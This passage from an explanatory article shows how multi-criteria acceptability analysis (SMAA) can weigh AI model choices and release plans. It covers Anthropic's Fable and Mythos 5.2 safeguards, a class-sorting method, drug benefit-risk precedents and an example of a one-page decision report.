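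Votes on Arena, however, record which answer people liked, and dividing work between two models raises a safety problem. If the public could reach both A and B, an attacker would use B. The organisation should therefore divide the work by who has access to each model. A could answer residents, and B could help staff with case files behind a login if it meets the minimum standards for that use. Staff who paste in letters from outside could still expose B to hidden instructions. The organisation would also have to test and monitor two models instead of one.

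When people disagree about the same use, more draws won't help. The body with authority to decide should receive the question, the scores behind it, and each side's answer and reasons, not an average of the two sides' weights. It also needs a deadline for its decision, because delay favours whatever system is already running.

### Release plans for one model

A developer can use the same steps with release plans as the rows of the table. These scores are invented, and only two criteria count:

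| Release plan | Protection against misuse | Benefit to users | First when the weight on protection is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | 100 | 0 | above 0.86 |
| Vetted organisations only | 95 | 30 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Everyone, with safeguards | 85 | 80 | 0.24 to 0.83 |
| Everyone, without safeguards | 20 | 100 | below 0.24 |

Release with safeguards comes first for 59.8% of weights drawn uniformly. A developer, unlike a buyer choosing a single model, can also combine plans. Suppose it gives everyone the version with safeguards and gives vetted organisations a version with fewer. If this combined plan scores 83 and 88 on the two criteria, it comes first for weights between 0.16 and 0.80, and release with safeguards alone comes first for only 3.3% of weights. The list of options therefore needs to include combined plans, because otherwise the analysis may recommend only one part of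 the best plan.

The table also treats release as a single choice, although a developer can give a few organisations access first and widen it later. It can't easily restrict access again once people have downloaded the model's weights (here, the numbers that make up the model). A cautious first step leaves the developer more options, and the scores should include that advantage.

### One model released as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

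Anthropic released one model in two forms on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos's safeguards as more permissive, mainly in those two fields.

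In this case, Anthropic changed the scores of its own release options, although no one has reported that it sampled weights for the decision.

The first pair came out in June. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient and had given only a handful of organisations access, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public version, Fable 5, passed questions on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledges that some of the requests passed on would be harmless.

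Some users were affected much more than that average suggests, because the safeguards at first blocked almost all biology questions. In August, Anthropic rewrote its filters' rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the new rules sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model but still blocked dual-use work such as virology.

In September, by contrast, the company widened its safety margin for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the new model's greater hacking ability called for the wider margin, which would block some benign uses. Anthropic still expected fewer mistaken blocks than at Fable 5's launch. Each of these changes would create a new candidate in a score table.

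In the November biology assessment, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 remained below its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what result would have crossed the threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The figure had almost doubled, but outsiders could not tell how much further it had to rise. Sampling weights could not have answered Mowshowitz's question, because weights do not set a cut-off.

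### Sorting options into classes

A ranking always puts some option first, even if none is good enough. SMAA-TRI instead sorts options into ordered classes, such as "reject", "restricted use" and "general use". Tervonen, Figueira and colleagues (2009), in *A stochastic method for robustness analysis in sorting problems*, built it on an older sorting method called ELECTRE TRI. In simplified form, it works like this:

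1. For each boundary between two classes, set a reference score on every criterion.
2. Add up the weights of the criteria on which the option reaches the reference score.
3. Let the option into the higher class if this total reaches a required level, called the cutting level, and no single score is bad enough to trigger a veto.
4. Repeat with new weights and, if they are uncertain, new reference scores and cutting levels. Count how often the option lands in each class.

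The share of draws that place an option in a class is its class acceptability. Suppose general use has reference scores of 85 for jailbreak robustness, 75 for privacy and 80 for benign requests, with a cutting level of 0.75. Restricted use has much lower reference scores, which all three models reach. A meets every reference score for general use, so it qualifies in all draws. B misses only the jailbreak robustness score, so it qualifies when that criterion has at most a quarter of the weight, which is 43.8% of evenly sampled draws. C misses only the privacy score and also qualifies in 43.8%. If the analyst samples the cutting level evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, both figures become 43.0%.

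B and C get the same result, although B falls short by 33.6 points and C by 5.6, because the simplified rule counts only whether a model passes. The full method can give partial credit for a near miss. A veto on any score more than 30 points short would keep B out of general use whatever the weights, so it would act as a minimum standard within the sorting procedure.

Sorting has the advantage that adding another candidate doesn't change any other model's class, but someone has to choose the reference scores, the cutting level and the vetoes. *Stochastic ordinal regression for multiple criteria sorting problems* (2013) offers an alternative closer to the weighted sum. The decision-maker assigns a few example options to classes, and the method finds the scoring rules that agree with those examples. For each remaining option, it then reports which classes are possible, which are certain, and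 how often each one occurs across those rules.

### The precedent in medicine

The closest established use of SMAA is weighing a medicine's benefits against its risks. In 2011 Tervonen, van Valkenhoef and three colleagues published an SMAA model for this, and IMI PROTECT, a European research project on drug safety, tested the method on three medicines.

IMI PROTECT's *Stochastic Multi-Criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)* describes a comparison of the antibiotic telithromycin with other treatments for flare-ups of chronic bronchitis, based on the cure rate and several side effects. Telithromycin came first in 25% of simulations with fixed weights and 22% with evenly sampled weights. The 25% reflects only uncertainty about the medical evidence, while the 22% also reflects uncertainty about what people value. The project concluded that telithromycin was the worse option either way. The project's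 scales ran between the lowest and highest confidence limits of the treatments compared, so the 22% figure has the weakness of min-max scaling.

The warfarin study is a better model for reporting because it shows which priorities would reverse its result, and a doctor can reject those priorities without knowing anything about weight spaces. Warfarin prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause bleeding. With weights based on published estimates of how bad each outcome is, warfarin beat no treatment in nearly every simulation. IMI PROTECT found that this result would reverse only if a minor bleed counted for more than a death or a disabling stroke, and a major bleed for several times more.

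Sometimes the weights hardly affect which option comes first. Tervonen, Naci and colleagues (2015) compared statins in *Applying Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis to Comparative Benefit-Risk Assessment* and found that fluvastatin was likely to be their decision-maker's first choice regardless of how much preference information they used.

The project found it extremely helpful that weights could be exact, within a range or missing. It also had difficulties that an AI buyer should expect. The software offered few choices, nobody was sure how best to obtain people's preferences, and the simulations treated the criteria as independent, though it was unclear whether that mattered. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)* recommends the method for further appraisal. It considers the final percentages simple to interpret but the mathematics demanding. That is too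 optimistic about the percentages, because people easily mistake the share of possible weights that favour an option for the probability that the option is the right choice.

Medicine is also an easier case than AI. Drug trials count deaths and strokes in patients, whereas safety scores are based on a model's answers to test prompts, so their relation to actual harm is much less certain. AI models also face attackers who search for prompts that break them, a problem that a drug such as warfarin doesn't have. A patient usually bears both the benefit and the risk of a treatment, but an AI service may give one resident a quick answer and leak another's address. Finally, medicines regulators have legal authority to judge the trade-off, while a city may first have to find out who has that authority.

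Saint-Hilary, Robert and colleagues (2018) warn in *A novel measure of drug benefit–risk assessment based on Scale Loss Score* that scoring drugs by a weighted sum can lead to recommending ones with no benefit or with extreme risk. Sampling the weights doesn't prevent this, so the case for minimum standards applies to drugs as well as AI models.

### Who owns the judgement

Critics can object that SMAA helps decision-makers avoid responsibility. An official who writes that A "came first in 59.3% of simulations" gives a technical-sounding reason without committing anyone to a view about privacy or misuse. The method's history gives the objection some support, since the Finnish planners used it partly because politicians did not want to state their preferences in public.

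The 59.3% figure depends on the weight distribution and scale that the analyst chose, so it is not a reason to choose A. The reason has to be an answer to the deciding question, and the opposite answer must lead to a different choice. For example, the council could say, "We accept more needless refusals and weaker privacy scores because we consider successful misuse of a public service much worse." Residents can dispute that judgment, and a later council can reverse it.

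Decision-makers who answer one question commit only to whether jailbreak robustness should have more or less than about a fifth of the weight, rather than to a full set of weights. A divided council may find this easier to vote on, but it also lets members hide how strongly they feel. Fixing all the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone takes responsibility either, because a committee can adopt a consultant's weights without discussing them. Under both methods, a named person or body should sign the value judgement.

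### A one-page report

The report should put that judgement on the same page as the figures. This example uses the results for A, B and C, with an invented board, minimum standards and decision:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and decision-maker | Which model answers residents' enquiries; the city's executive board |
| Candidates | A, B and C, with exact versions, filters, settings and test dates attached |
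| Minimum standards | Jailbreak robustness 50, privacy 60; all three pass |
| Scale and weights | Original percentages; all weight vectors equally likely; areas calculated exactly |
| First places | A 59.3%, B 35.9%, C 4.8% |
| Last places | A 11.5%, B 53.8%, C 34.7% |
| Largest loss | A 12.4 points, B 47.1, C 21.7 |
| Whom each model suits | A: people who give jailbreak robustness more than about a fifth of the weight. B: people who give it less. C: people who care mostly about benign requests, somewhat about jailbreaks and little about privacy |
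| Errors in the scores | With three-point errors, the confidence factors are 0.98 for A, 0.99 for B and 0.62 for C |
| Settings that change the leader | Min-max scaling favours B; using all nine aiXamine criteria favours C |
| Deciding question | Are 47 points more jailbreak robustness worth about 12 points less on both privacy and benign requests? |
| Answers | Service manager yes; data protection officer no |
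| Choice and reason | A, because the board considers successful misuse worse than the extra refusals and the weaker privacy score |
| Main objection | The data protection officer prefers B by 3.4 points; the city will test A again with a filter for personal data |
| Reasons to reopen the decision | A new model version, a privacy test closer to the city's own records, or far fewer attacks than expected |
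| Signed by | The chair of the board, with the date |
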